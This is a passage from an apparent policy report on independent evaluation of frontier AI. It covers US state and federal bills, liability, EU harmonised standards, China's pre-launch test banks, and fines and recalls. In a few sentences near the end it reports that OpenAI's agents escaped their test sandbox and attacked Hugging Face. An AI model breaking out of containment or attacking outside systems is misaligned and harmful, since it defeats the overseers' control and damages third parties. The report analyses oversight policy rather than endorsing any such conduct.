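Virginia considered a more ambitious scheme before settling for a study. The February version of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026) would have had the state's IT agency license IVOs for particular risks. Each applicant would have proposed its own definition of acceptable risk and ways to measure it, subject to the state's approval. Participation would have been voluntary for developers.

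An IVO would have lost its licence if a model it had verified caused material harm of the kind the IVO was supposed to prevent, although the agency could have given it a chance to fix the problem. This would have given the evaluator a financial reason to be strict, which a fee from the developer doesn't. But whether harm occurs depends partly on luck, so a careful evaluator could lose its licence while a careless one kept its own for years. The threat would work better for common harms than for rare ones such as an engineered pathogen.

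The measure that Governor Abigail Spanberger signed in April kept none of this. HB 797 and its Senate companion, SB 384, only direct a legislative commission to study whether a framework for IVOs would be feasible. The measure passed the two chambers 84 to 14 and 40 to 0, according to Fathom (2026), a group that promotes IVOs. *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (Virginia General Assembly, 2026) set a deadline of 1 November 2026 for the report, and *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (Virginia General Assembly, 2026) provided $25,000 for the work. Transparency Coalition expects that a licensing bill could follow in early 2027.

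Other states are taking different approaches. Connecticut enacted a pilot in May that lets the state select up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against standards it sets, according to Kalkar and colleagues. A bill in Ohio would create a voluntary licence.

#### Congress

In June 2026 members of Congress released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the draft would have made the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, the main licensing authority for IVOs that assess frontier models for catastrophic risk. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act the following month, and Kalkar and colleagues still listed it as a proposal in November.

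The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a "large" frontier developer to have an annual audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. Any competent third party without a financial interest in the company could carry out the audit. A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to retain a licensed IVO to judge both whether the framework is adequate and whether the company follows it.

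In the pathogen example, an auditor checking compliance with the company's framework could pass a model that helped novices get 25 steps right, if the framework allowed it. An IVO would have to judge whether the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks, which is how the bill defines acceptable mitigation. That would require estimating both the benefits of a general-purpose model and the chance of a disaster, and reasonable evaluators could differ enormously on either. Developers could then look for an IVO whose estimates suited them.

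The bill contains several protections against this:

- The IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer couldn't soften it first.
- The developer would have to give timely access to records, staff and systems, with fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing.
- The government could order another assessment to reproduce or validate the findings, which comes closest to the repeat checks in Gujarat.
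- An IVO whose verified models proved unacceptably risky would lose its licence unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

The last rule gives IVOs a reason to report problems frankly. An IVO that writes "no meaningful increase" to please a client risks losing its licence if the model later proves dangerous, while one that reports the problem and proposes an adequate fix may keep its licence. The rule could also encourage IVOs to list every conceivable weakness, which would make serious warnings harder to notice.

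The verification section doesn't require developers to change IVOs after a certain number of years, and it doesn't stop them from replacing a strict one. It also grants licensed IVOs immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, a small nonprofit might be unable to insure itself against claims for a disaster. But someone in Elisabeth Schmitt's position could not recover damages from an evaluator that had only been careless.

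The bill would also stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in certain areas, including outside audits. Illinois would probably be unable to enforce its own audit requirement, although lawyers could argue about what counts as "new". Supporters of a single national system would welcome this, but Illinois would then depend on the federal government's willingness to enforce the replacement.

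### Should passing reduce liability?

An early version of SB 813 would have given developers a stronger reason to seek certification. According to the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified model injured someone or damaged property, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care. The claimant could still have won by proving that the developer had not. Legislators removed the presumption. Under the final law, an audit that follows an approved standard is relevant to a lawsuit but doesn't decide it.

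Claimants usually have to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption's effect would have depended on how much evidence courts required to overcome it. It could still have mattered a great deal to a claimant who began the case without access to the developer's internal records.

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, argued for a voluntary certification scheme for AI developers in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies supervised by the government would certify developers, who in return would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models.

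New York City's experience with hiring software supports part of the argument. Publishing an unfavorable bias audit exposed employers to discrimination claims, and some kept their audits private. If an AI developer never asks for an evaluation, there is no critical report that a court could order it to disclose. A promise of protection could therefore make careful companies less reluctant to take part.

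Liability protection makes passing an evaluation more valuable, even when the evaluator is wrong. A developer that chooses and pays its evaluator would have a stronger reason to look for an easy one, and the evaluator would have a more valuable certificate to sell. PIP kept its certification while it sold implants with the wrong silicone. Under a rule like the early SB 813, customers who sued would have faced a presumption that the company had been careful.

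The protection could also extend beyond what the evaluator assessed. Suppose an IVO certifies a model for answering medical questions, and the developer later connects it to laboratory software. If the certificate still counted in a lawsuit over the laboratory software, the developer would benefit from it even though the IVO had not tested that use. Kalkar and colleagues recommend limiting a finding to the version, uses and conditions that the evaluator assessed.

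Liability protection is easier to justify if someone other than the developer selects the evaluator, if the protection covers only the version and use that were assessed, and if the developer loses it for withholding evidence. Legislators could also limit the use of the audit report as evidence against the company, while leaving injured people free to prove their case in other ways. This would reduce the legal risk of commissioning a rigorous audit without treating a certificate as proof of care. But it could also prevent injured people from using the clearest evidence that a company knew of a danger.

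### Too few evaluators

These schemes depend on having enough people who can evaluate AI systems. NetChoice cited a shortage of evaluators in its objection to the Illinois law. Kalkar and colleagues support independent verification, but they also say that the evaluator workforce, its standards and the bodies that would oversee it are immature.

The numbers needed for frontier developers may be modest. METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic took the equivalent of one person working for 27.5 weeks. If five developers each needed an assessment of that size twice a year, the total would be

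5 × 2 × 27.5 = 275 weeks of work

which is about six people working full time. That covers only one question. An assessment that also examined pathogens, cyberattacks, loss of control and the company's safeguards might need ten times as much work, but sixty people would still be a small profession. The difficulty is finding people with the right expertise, and developers can usually pay them more.

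Kalkar and colleagues want IVOs to evaluate AI systems in the settings where people use them, as well as frontier models before release, which would make the job much larger. The same model may draft emails in one company and screen job applicants in another, and only the second use may warrant an outside evaluation. Even if lawmakers required evaluations only for high-risk uses, the mandate could cover thousands of employers, hospitals and banks. A shortage of evaluators is a much stronger objection to a mandate on that scale than to one for a handful of developers.

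Strict independence rules worsen the shortage of evaluators, including for the European Commission when it appoints its own experts. Suppose six groups can evaluate frontier models, and each has worked for three of the five largest developers in the past year. A rule against recent contracts with any developer would exclude all six, while a rule against recent contracts with the developer being assessed would leave two or three candidates for each company if the contracts were spread evenly. A regulator could then choose among them by lot.

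Waiting for a larger profession to develop by itself may not work, because few people will train for work that nobody has to buy. A mandate with a fixed starting date would create demand. Illinois, for example, has given companies until 2028. But if the date is too soon, companies may have to hire firms that know little about AI, and readers may trust those firms' reports more than they should.

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to retain an IVO starting one year after the Department of Commerce first licensed one with capacity to take on a client, or later for companies that grew into the category. This timing protects developers from having to hire an evaluator before any is available, but the duty would never begin if the department licensed none. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number of licensed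 IVOs, their capacity and their independence from the industry.

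## How a technical standard gains legal force

Even an evaluator the developer can't choose or dismiss needs criteria for judging the model. In the earlier example, evaluators could describe four extra laboratory steps out of 40 as "a small increase" or "no meaningful increase". A technical standard could define which description applies, but companies are free to ignore it until a law, a contract or a court gives it legal force.

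### Benchmarks, standards, codes and laws

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring method used to compare models. The 40 laboratory steps could serve as one. A technical standard is a document from a recognised body that sets out how to do something or what a product must achieve. For the laboratory exercise, it might specify how many novices to recruit, which version of the model to give them and how to report the uncertainty in the result. A code of practice contains commitments that companies choose to make, such as running the exercise before every release. A legal requirement applies whether or not the company agrees. A law might forbid the release of any model that helps novices complete ten extra steps.

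A benchmark alone makes a poor legal test. Ho and colleagues point out that fixed questions can't capture how people use a system or try to attack it. A model may also have been trained on the questions, and once most models score close to 100 per cent, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them.

### Four routes to legal force

The AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and has no legal force by itself. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published it in January 2023. Organisations that follow it assign responsibility for AI risks and identify, measure and manage them. It doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so two developers could follow it equally well and reach opposite decisions about releasing the model in the example.

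A technical standard can gain legal force when a statute cites it. A 2025 Montana law requires operators who let AI control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy that "considers" the latest version of NIST's framework. An operator could consider the framework and still reject much of it.

A statute can also create a presumption of conformity, under which anyone who follows the standard is presumed to meet the law's requirement unless someone shows otherwise. Companies can comply in another way, but then they have to show that their method meets the requirement. The EU relies heavily on this approach.

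Courts can use a standard as evidence of reasonable care, though American courts usually treat compliance as relevant but not decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tugs at the time didn't carry radios. An AI developer could likewise follow its industry's usual practice and still be found careless. Texas gives NIST's work more weight in its AI law, which has been in force since January 2026. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or a similar recognised framework.

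Finally, a public buyer can write a standard into its contracts. Ho and colleagues describe a 2025 White House memo under which federal agencies must test "high-impact" AI under realistic conditions before using it, write an impact assessment, and have an independent reviewer within the agency look for gaps. A companion memo on procurement calls for plans that define measurable outcomes for officials to monitor. An agency buying software to screen benefit claims could therefore require the vendor to follow NIST's framework and supply test results. Federal agencies reported 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, so such terms could reach many products, but a developer that doesn't want the government's business can ignore them.

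### The EU route, step by step

The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people for credit. The requirements are general, and the Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* and the Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman describe how these gain legal force:

1. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write a standard. For the AI Act it asked CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies.
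2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standard, and CEN and CENELEC publish it after consultation and voting.
3. The Commission reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the Act.
4. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the *Official Journal*, where the EU publishes its laws.
5. From then on, following the standard gives a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers.

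EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete all five steps. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and the citation took effect on 14 October. A company that followed the standard between those dates couldn't yet claim the presumption.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard covers how a company sets up, runs and maintains its quality management system. A company that sells hiring software could use the standard to organise how it tests the software and corrects faults. That would not create a presumption that the software was accurate or free of bias, because a well-organised company can still sell faulty software.

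Even for quality management, it is slightly unclear whether the presumption applies. The Commission's standardisation request describes it as covering Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, on subjects such as data, human oversight and accuracy. But EN 18286 mainly serves Article 17, on quality management, as the Estonian standards body EVS notes. A 2026 amendment to the Act refers to a presumption for both groups of duties, which suggests that legislators meant to include Article 17.

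Because these standards have so much legal effect, it matters who can write and read them. In 2024 the EU Court of Justice ruled that the public had a right to see four harmonised standards, three of them on toys, because such standards form part of EU law. It is harder for the public to follow how standards are drafted. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, raised the transparency of AI standards development with the Commission on 27 November.

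### Late standards and postponed rules

The Commission first asked for AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final. A presentation published by the Council of the European Union gives the original deadline as April 2025. A new request moved it to August 2026, when most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Even if CEN and CENELEC had met that deadline, companies would have had almost no time to adopt the standards.

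In his newsletter, Adam Leon Smith blames the delay partly on the need for agreement within an unusually large and diverse committee. He also says that the EU was asking for standards in areas with no state of the art to write down. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts and that some standards could skip the final formal vote. These measures saved time but weakened the broad agreement that is supposed to justify giving private documents legal effect.

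The following month the Commission proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, which they set in an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Cooley (2026) sets out the changes:

| High-risk systems | Old date | Date now in law |
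|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, such as those for hiring, education, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Cooley describes late standards as the main reason for postponing the Annex III rules. The recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) also cite member states' delays in setting up enforcement authorities.

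The delay also has a lasting effect, because a system already on the market when the rules start to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A private employer could therefore keep using hiring software first sold in November 2027 for years without the high-risk rules applying to it.

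### Which systems need an outside assessor

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must check it against the Act in a conformity assessment. Some systems, but not most of those in Annex III, need an assessment involving a notified body, a private certifier of the kind that assessed PIP's breast implants. The rules come from the European Commission's *Article 43* and, for regulated products, from the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

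| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as face or emotion recognition, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems where standards are missing or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body, or a public authority if the system is for police, immigration or asylum work |
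| All other Annex III systems, including those for hiring, education and credit | The provider |
| AI in regulated products | Whoever the law on that product requires |

For biometric systems, a harmonised standard can guide an outside assessor or let the provider do the assessment instead. EN 18286 doesn't cover the technical requirements for the system itself, so following it alone isn't enough to qualify for self-assessment. If the other standards aren't ready by December 2027, providers of new biometric systems will need a notified body, unless the Commission issues its own specifications for them to follow.

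Manufacturers of regulated products can also avoid outside assessment in some cases. If the law on their product lets manufacturers who apply harmonised standards assess it themselves, they can do so for a product containing high-risk AI, as long as the standards or Commission specifications they apply also cover all the AI Act's technical requirements.

The Omnibus changes who picks the assessor in one small group of cases. For example, a developer that builds an emotion-recognition system on its own general-purpose model and needs an outside assessment must apply to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body acting on its behalf. The developer still pays, but it can't seek out a lenient certifier as it could for most other products.

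New York City and the EU regulate hiring software differently. The city requires an outside audit but sets no minimum result. The EU will set requirements for accuracy, data and human oversight but let providers assess their own compliance. Regulators can investigate afterwards, and the Commission can extend outside assessment to more Annex III systems if self-assessment proves ineffective and there are enough notified bodies.

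### What signing the Code of Practice gives a developer

The Act regulates general-purpose models under separate rules that don't involve notified bodies. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which includes the commitment to outside evaluation, explains how they can do this. The Act doesn't give developers a presumption of conformity for signing the code, though commentators often say that it does.

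The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* gives developers three options:

- They can "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published.
- They can follow a harmonised standard once there is one, which gives them a presumption of conformity as far as the standard covers their duties.
- They can show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

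Signing therefore gives a developer an accepted way to make its case. Suppose the developer in the pathogen example signs the Code and submits tests showing that its model gives novices no meaningful help. The AI Office can't object that the developer used the wrong kind of framework, but it can conclude that the tests were too weak. Under a harmonised standard, the Office would also have to rebut the presumption that a developer who followed the standard had complied. Meta, which declined to sign, has the same legal duties but must explain and defend its own method.

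Article 56 used to allow the Commission to approve a code formally and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, according to the earlier text reproduced by ai-act-law.eu. The Omnibus removed that power. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the developers' duties and publishes its conclusion. According to a recital to the Omnibus, codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

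The amendment removed the power to approve a code, but Article 55 still refers to an "approved" one. The recital suggests that a code the Commission has assessed as adequate is enough, and a court would probably read Article 55 that way.

### China's test before launch

China sets numerical requirements for the release of public chatbots and other generative AI services. Under rules in force since August 2023, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, a new model can't launch to the public until the regulator has accepted the filing. An app built on someone else's filed model generally needs only a simpler local registration. The rules don't apply to models that a company uses only internally.

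The current national standard for the assessment is GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so it is not binding by itself, but providers need to show that they meet it to complete the filing.

Providers build three banks of questions and test the model on random samples from them.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Result needed |
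|---|---|---|---|
| General questions covering 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90 per cent of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95 per cent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5 per cent refused |

The last test stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses every question. It includes questions about Chinese history, culture and politics, which a cautious provider might otherwise block altogether.

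These tests measure whether a model gives acceptable answers to certain kinds of question, and the state decides what is acceptable. The 31 risks include discrimination and privacy violations, but also content that damages the country's image or incites people to overthrow the socialist system, so a high score partly measures political censorship.

The overall pass rate can also hide a serious weakness. Harm to people's physical or mental health is one of the risks for which the bank needs only 20 questions. In a bank of 2,000, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them:

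1,000 × (20 ÷ 2,000) = 10

A model that gave dangerous advice in all ten but handled everything else well would still pass with 99 per cent.

The tests also cannot show what a model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards. Because the provider writes the questions, it can train the model on similar ones. Regulators reduce this problem by testing the model with their own questions before they accept the filing.

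Even so, the Chinese system's fixed pass mark is an advantage over a promise of testing "as appropriate". A provider whose model refuses only 270 of the 300 questions it should refuse (90 per cent) has failed, and there is no need to argue about how to interpret the result.

### Standards need checks, and checks need standards

A company that sets its own standard and lets nobody check its compliance has only stated an intention. The Seoul commitments had this weakness because companies promised to set risk thresholds but didn't have to let outsiders check whether they kept to them. Self-assessment under the AI Act is somewhat stronger because the provider must keep documents that a regulator can demand. But if the regulator never asks for them, a provider that wrongly assesses its hiring software may not discover the mistake.

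Without a standard to audit against, an auditor's report is only an opinion, and nobody can show that a lenient one is wrong. Illinois will require its auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but hardly any exist yet for frontier AI safety. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) compared nine frameworks for frontier AI and found broad agreement that developers should publish a safety framework, assess risks and reduce them, but no clear agreement on the role of third-party evaluation.

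AI evaluation also lacks agreed measurements like those that made it possible to detect false pollution reports in Gujarat. The exceptions are a few questions, such as how often a tool selects men and women.

### Fixing poor tests into law

The main objection to setting standards early is that nobody yet knows how to test for many of the risks, so early standards may turn poor tests into legal duties. A developer that has passed the official test has less reason to look for dangers the test misses, and an evaluator with a better method may find clients pay only for the official one. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting too soon may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks.

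The objection is strongest against a numerical threshold for a capability that is hard to measure. If a law set the limit at 30 of the 40 laboratory steps, a model that helped novices complete 25 would be legal even if scientists later found that 20 were enough to be dangerous. Changing the number would require new legislation. Harmonised standards are also slow to replace. The first one for the AI Act took almost three and a half years from request to citation.

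Lawmakers can avoid this by citing the latest version of a standard, as Montana does with NIST's framework. But then whoever edits the standard also changes the law. In July 2025 the Trump administration called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. If NIST does, the guidance that Montana's operators have to consider will change without a vote in Montana.

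Waiting for standards also causes problems. The lack of standards has already helped delay the EU's high-risk rules for hiring software by 16 months, and some systems sold in the meantime may never have to comply. Companies keep testing while the standards bodies deliberate, and their practices can become the standard by default. CSIS found that the US state laws that passed were mostly modest and mirrored what the industry was already doing.

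It makes sense to standardise testing and reporting procedures before pass marks. Evaluators already know enough to require that a developer test the version it releases, keep the transcripts, report failed tests and state how uncertain the result is. An auditor could check compliance with all of these rules, and none would lock in a bad measure of danger. Setting a pass mark for how much a model may help with pathogens is much riskier, so the mark should be easy to revise, and meeting it should never excuse a developer from acting on other evidence of danger.

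Article 55 allows this approach because it requires evaluation under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" without naming a test. This lets methods improve, but until someone writes those protocols, the developer and the AI Office can disagree about what the state of the art is.

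## What follows from a bad result or a refusal

Suppose a law forbids the release of any model that helps novices complete more than 20 of the 40 laboratory steps, and an independent evaluator finds that a model helps them complete 25. The evaluator usually has no power to stop the release, so the result matters only if someone else can act on it. If the developer refused to give the evaluator access, there is no result, and the law has to deal with the refusal itself.

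### Six consequences and the ways around them

| Consequence | Who imposes it | How a developer might escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of the finding | The evaluator | By vetoing or redacting the report, if the contract allows |
| A promise to pause or hold back a model | The developer | By rewriting the promise |
| Fine | A regulator or court | By avoiding detection, or by paying and carrying on |
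| Damages | A court, in a lawsuit by an injured person | By settling, or because the claimant lacks evidence |
| Order to fix the model | A regulator | By leaving the market |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | A regulator | By keeping the model in-house, where there are no sales to stop |

Publishing a bad result has an effect only if customers, investors or journalists care about it, and they may not. The result may also never be published. In New York City, some employers whose hiring audits had poor results kept them private.

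Developers often promise that if a model reaches a certain level of danger, they will stop until they have better safeguards. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines. State laws give such promises some force by fining a developer that breaks its own safety framework, but a developer that loosens its framework and then follows the looser version hasn't broken it.

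A developer can't waive a fine, an order or a stranger's lawsuit, though it can fight all of them in court. A lawsuit requires an injured person who can prove the case. New York's law on frontier developers leaves them free to argue that someone else caused the harm, and it gives private people no right to sue over violations (New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*), so claimants have to rely on other laws.

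A recall is the most drastic of these measures. It works best on a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can switch it off. If the developer has published the weights, other people's copies will keep working.

### Penalties for danger and penalties for obstruction

A law can penalise a developer because its model is dangerous or because of how the developer treats the people checking it. California's SB 53 imposes penalties almost entirely for the second reason. Its penalty provision, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, lists four grounds: failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the company's own framework. New York's law lists the same four grounds.

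Neither list includes releasing a dangerous model, so a developer whose own framework permitted the release would face no penalty as long as it had completed the required paperwork and told the truth. The rule on truthfulness also exempts false statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A developer that described four extra steps as "no meaningful increase" could probably use that exemption.

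The EU AI Act covers both kinds of misconduct. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model that intentionally or negligently:

- breaks the Act's rules for such models
- ignores a request for information, or supplies information that is incorrect, incomplete or misleading
- fails to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested
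- fails to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation

Refusing access is a separate ground for punishment, so the Commission does not have to prove that the model is dangerous. Otherwise, a developer could benefit from withholding the only evidence against it.

Refusals are also easy to detect, because whoever asked for access knows that they didn't get it. But the penalty has to be large enough to deter them. If an evaluation might expose a violation that carries a $1.5 billion fine, and refusing costs $3 million, a company has a financial reason to refuse. The EU sets the same maximum fine for refusals and violations, which removes most of that advantage. The daily fines for refusal in the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill on licensed evaluators, could reach $365 million over a year.

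Misdescribed results are much harder to catch. A developer might report the 13 steps that novices completed with the public version of a model and leave out the 25 they completed with the helpful-only version. Someone would have to see the original transcripts, or hear from an employee, to know that anything was missing.

### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about money will compare the fine it can expect with what it saves by breaking the rule. In the simplest model, a fine deters when

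p × F > C

where *p* is the chance that the regulator detects the violation and imposes the fine, *F* is the size of the fine, and *C* is the cost of complying.

Take a developer with $50 billion in annual turnover that would have to spend $20 million on the tests a law requires. New York and Illinois can fine it at most $3 million for a repeat violation. Even if the regulator were certain to catch it, the fine would be

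1 × $3 million = $3 million

so skipping the tests would still save $17 million. The EU's maximum of 3 per cent of turnover is $1.5 billion for this company, and the fine deters if

p > $20 million ÷ $1.5 billion ≈ 1.3%

Giving outsiders access raises *p*. Suppose a regulator who reads only what a company publishes has a 1 per cent chance of discovering that the company skipped the tests. The expected EU fine is then $15 million, which is less than the tests cost. If evaluators who can read the internal records raise the chance to 10 per cent, the expected fine is $150 million and the company should run the tests. With a $3 million maximum fine, the same access raises the expected fine from $30,000 to $300,000, which is too little to change the company's decision. The small size of the AI Office's evaluation team also matters, because powers that nobody has time to use hardly raise *p*.

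#### What the calculation leaves out

The EU figure is a maximum. The Commission has to consider the gravity and duration of a violation and keep the fine proportionate. If the developer expected a fine of a tenth of the maximum, compliance would be cheaper only if the chance of being fined were above 13 per cent.

Compliance can also cost far more than the tests. If a bad result delayed a launch and lost the company 1 per cent of its annual turnover, complying would cost $500 million plus the tests. Even the full EU fine would then deter non-compliance only if the chance of detection were at least about 35 per cent. Companies are therefore more likely to run required tests than to act on bad results.

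Repeated violations, however, raise the total penalty. At New York's rates of $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one, the total would exceed $20 million at the eighth violation. In California, where each violation costs at most $1 million, exceeding $20 million would take at least 21 violations. The total depends heavily on whether a court treats a year without testing as one violation or many, and neither state's penalty clause explains how to count violations.

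Companies also worry about their reputations, so even a small fine can be effective if it comes with an official finding that the company lied. The same worry gives them a reason to hide problems. A court order differs from a fine because a company can't simply pay to ignore it, and ignoring it can lead to further sanctions.

Finally, some failures aren't deliberate. OpenAI didn't choose to have its agents attack Hugging Face, so no fine could have deterred the attack directly. But the company might have spent more on isolating its tests if it had risked a fine.

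### A thousandfold difference in maximum fines

The table applies the calculation to the same developer, with $50 billion in turnover and a compliance cost of $20 million.

| Law | Maximum fine | Who enforces it | In force | Chance of a maximum fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney General, in court | Since January 2026 | Even certainty is not enough |
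| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Attorney General, in court | From January 2027 | Even certainty is not enough |
| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Attorney General | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Even certainty is not enough |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Since August 2026 | About 1.3 per cent |

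California and New York both considered larger fines than they adopted. California's legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million before passing SB 53. New York first set its maximums at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat, then amended them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The original $30 million maximum could have deterred the imagined company from a repeat violation only if the chance of detection were above 67 per cent.

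New York also has a daily penalty of $1,000 for developers that don't file the required disclosures, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. At that rate, a developer's penalties would take nearly 55 years to reach $20 million. When Illinois's governor signed SB 315, Attorney General Kwame Raoul conceded that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough" and called it a beginning, as quoted in Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

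Small fines make more sense for the main duties in these laws, such as publishing a framework or reporting an incident. Those duties cost little to meet, so a penalty of $1 million could be enough to make a company comply. The Illinois audit is more expensive, and a developer that didn't want to let an auditor in could treat the penalty as a fee. It would still have to explain to customers and the Attorney General why it was breaking the law every year.

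The EU's percentage-based maximum fine rises with a company's turnover, but it can still be lower than the cost of complying. At a turnover of €500 million, the percentage and fixed maximums are both €15 million, so a developer of that size facing a compliance cost of €20 million would save money by breaking the rules, even if it paid the maximum fine. Smaller companies may also spend less on compliance, since they usually have fewer models to test.

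### What the Commission can do to a model

The Commission doesn't have to start with a fine. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets it request that a developer:

- take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, on matters such as documentation and the appointment of an EU representative
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU
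- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it

A developer that fails to comply with a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover. The Commission can use the second power even if the developer has broken no rules. If the model in the example helped novices with 25 steps and the developer had met all its obligations under the Act, the Commission could still demand stronger safeguards. It would first have to evaluate the model, so access is a legal precondition for this remedy as well as a source of evidence.

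The first power in Article 93 doesn't mention Article 55, which requires developers to test models with systemic risk, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. A developer that neglected these duties could still face a fine or a restriction, but the Commission couldn't use this power to order it to comply.

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. This could prevent the developer from quietly rewriting an if-then promise. If the developer breaks a binding commitment, the Commission can reopen fine proceedings that it had closed.

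#### Interim measures

A dangerous model might reach millions of people before an evaluation ends, so the European Commission's implementing regulation allows interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before proceedings to impose a fine begin. These measures require both an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a prima facie finding that the developer has infringed the Act, meaning that the evidence points to an infringement at first sight, without a full investigation.

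Suppose that a week before a launch, an employee sends the AI Office transcripts showing that novices completed 25 steps, but the developer has reported only 13 to the Office. The Office would have signs of both an urgent risk and an infringement, and the Commission could block the launch as an interim measure while it investigated. If the developer had reported all 25 steps and complied with its other duties, the measure would be harder to justify, because there might be no infringement.

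A developer could challenge this power in court. The Act authorises the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fine proceedings, and a ban on selling a model is arguably more than a procedural detail. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict models.

Fines take longer because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer can ask to see the Commission's file, with other companies' secrets removed. If the developer appeals, the EU Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

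#### From a threat of recall to the first cases

On 11 September 2026 a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Cornelißen reports that Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, answered that it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to Cornelißen, this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

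The Commission does not appear to have ordered a recall or fined the developer of a general-purpose model since then. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it was preparing formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Two days later the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers to its questions, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Opening a case would not mean either company had broken the law.

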